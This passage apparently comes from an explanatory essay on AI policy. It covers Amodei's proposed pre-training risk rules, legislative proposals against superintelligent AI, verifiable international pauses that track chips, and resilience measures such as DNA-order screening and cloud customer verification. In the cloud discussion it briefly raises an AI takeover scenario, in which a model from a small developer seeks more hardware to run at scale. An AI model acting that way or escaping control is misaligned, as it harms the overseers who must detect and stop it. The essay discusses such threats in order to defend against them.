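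Amodei proposes rules that rely more on examination. Developers would assess risks before training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the government could block unsafe models, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build advanced AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar find the plan too weak and have proposed a law against superintelligent AI. Any such law would need the president's signature or 67 votes in the Senate, which Wiblin thinks will be hard to get.

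An international ban would address the worry about authoritarian countries if countries could verify each other's compliance. Barnett cites the treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. If chip production continued during a pause, anyone who broke the pause would have more hardware to train with. This is one reason the proposed agreement tracks chips as well as training runs.

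### Preparing for the spread

If thresholds only delay the spread of dangerous abilities, people can use the delay to prepare. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as a few months in which defenders can use the best AI before attackers have anything similar. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seems to have reached the same conclusion. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads its June 2026 warning as an admission that nobody can keep AI's hacking abilities from people who would misuse them.

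Some preparation is possible without knowing which model an attacker will use. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies that make DNA to order should screen requests, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon even if AI supplied the instructions. They also want large cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and be able to shut down harmful AI quickly. These cloud measures would also help against a takeover, because an AI from a small developer has to find more hardware before it can run in large numbers.

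But a few months is a short time for work of this kind. Banks and hospitals can take years to replace old software, while the delay for hacking may be only four months. A longer delay would help a lot even if it eventually ended. This is the strongest reason to combine thresholds with resilience.

Resilience helps least against the first system of its kind, because defenders have no earlier example to study. They can study that system to prepare for those built by followers. If the first system is dangerous, its developer or an inspector has to find out while it is still under control.
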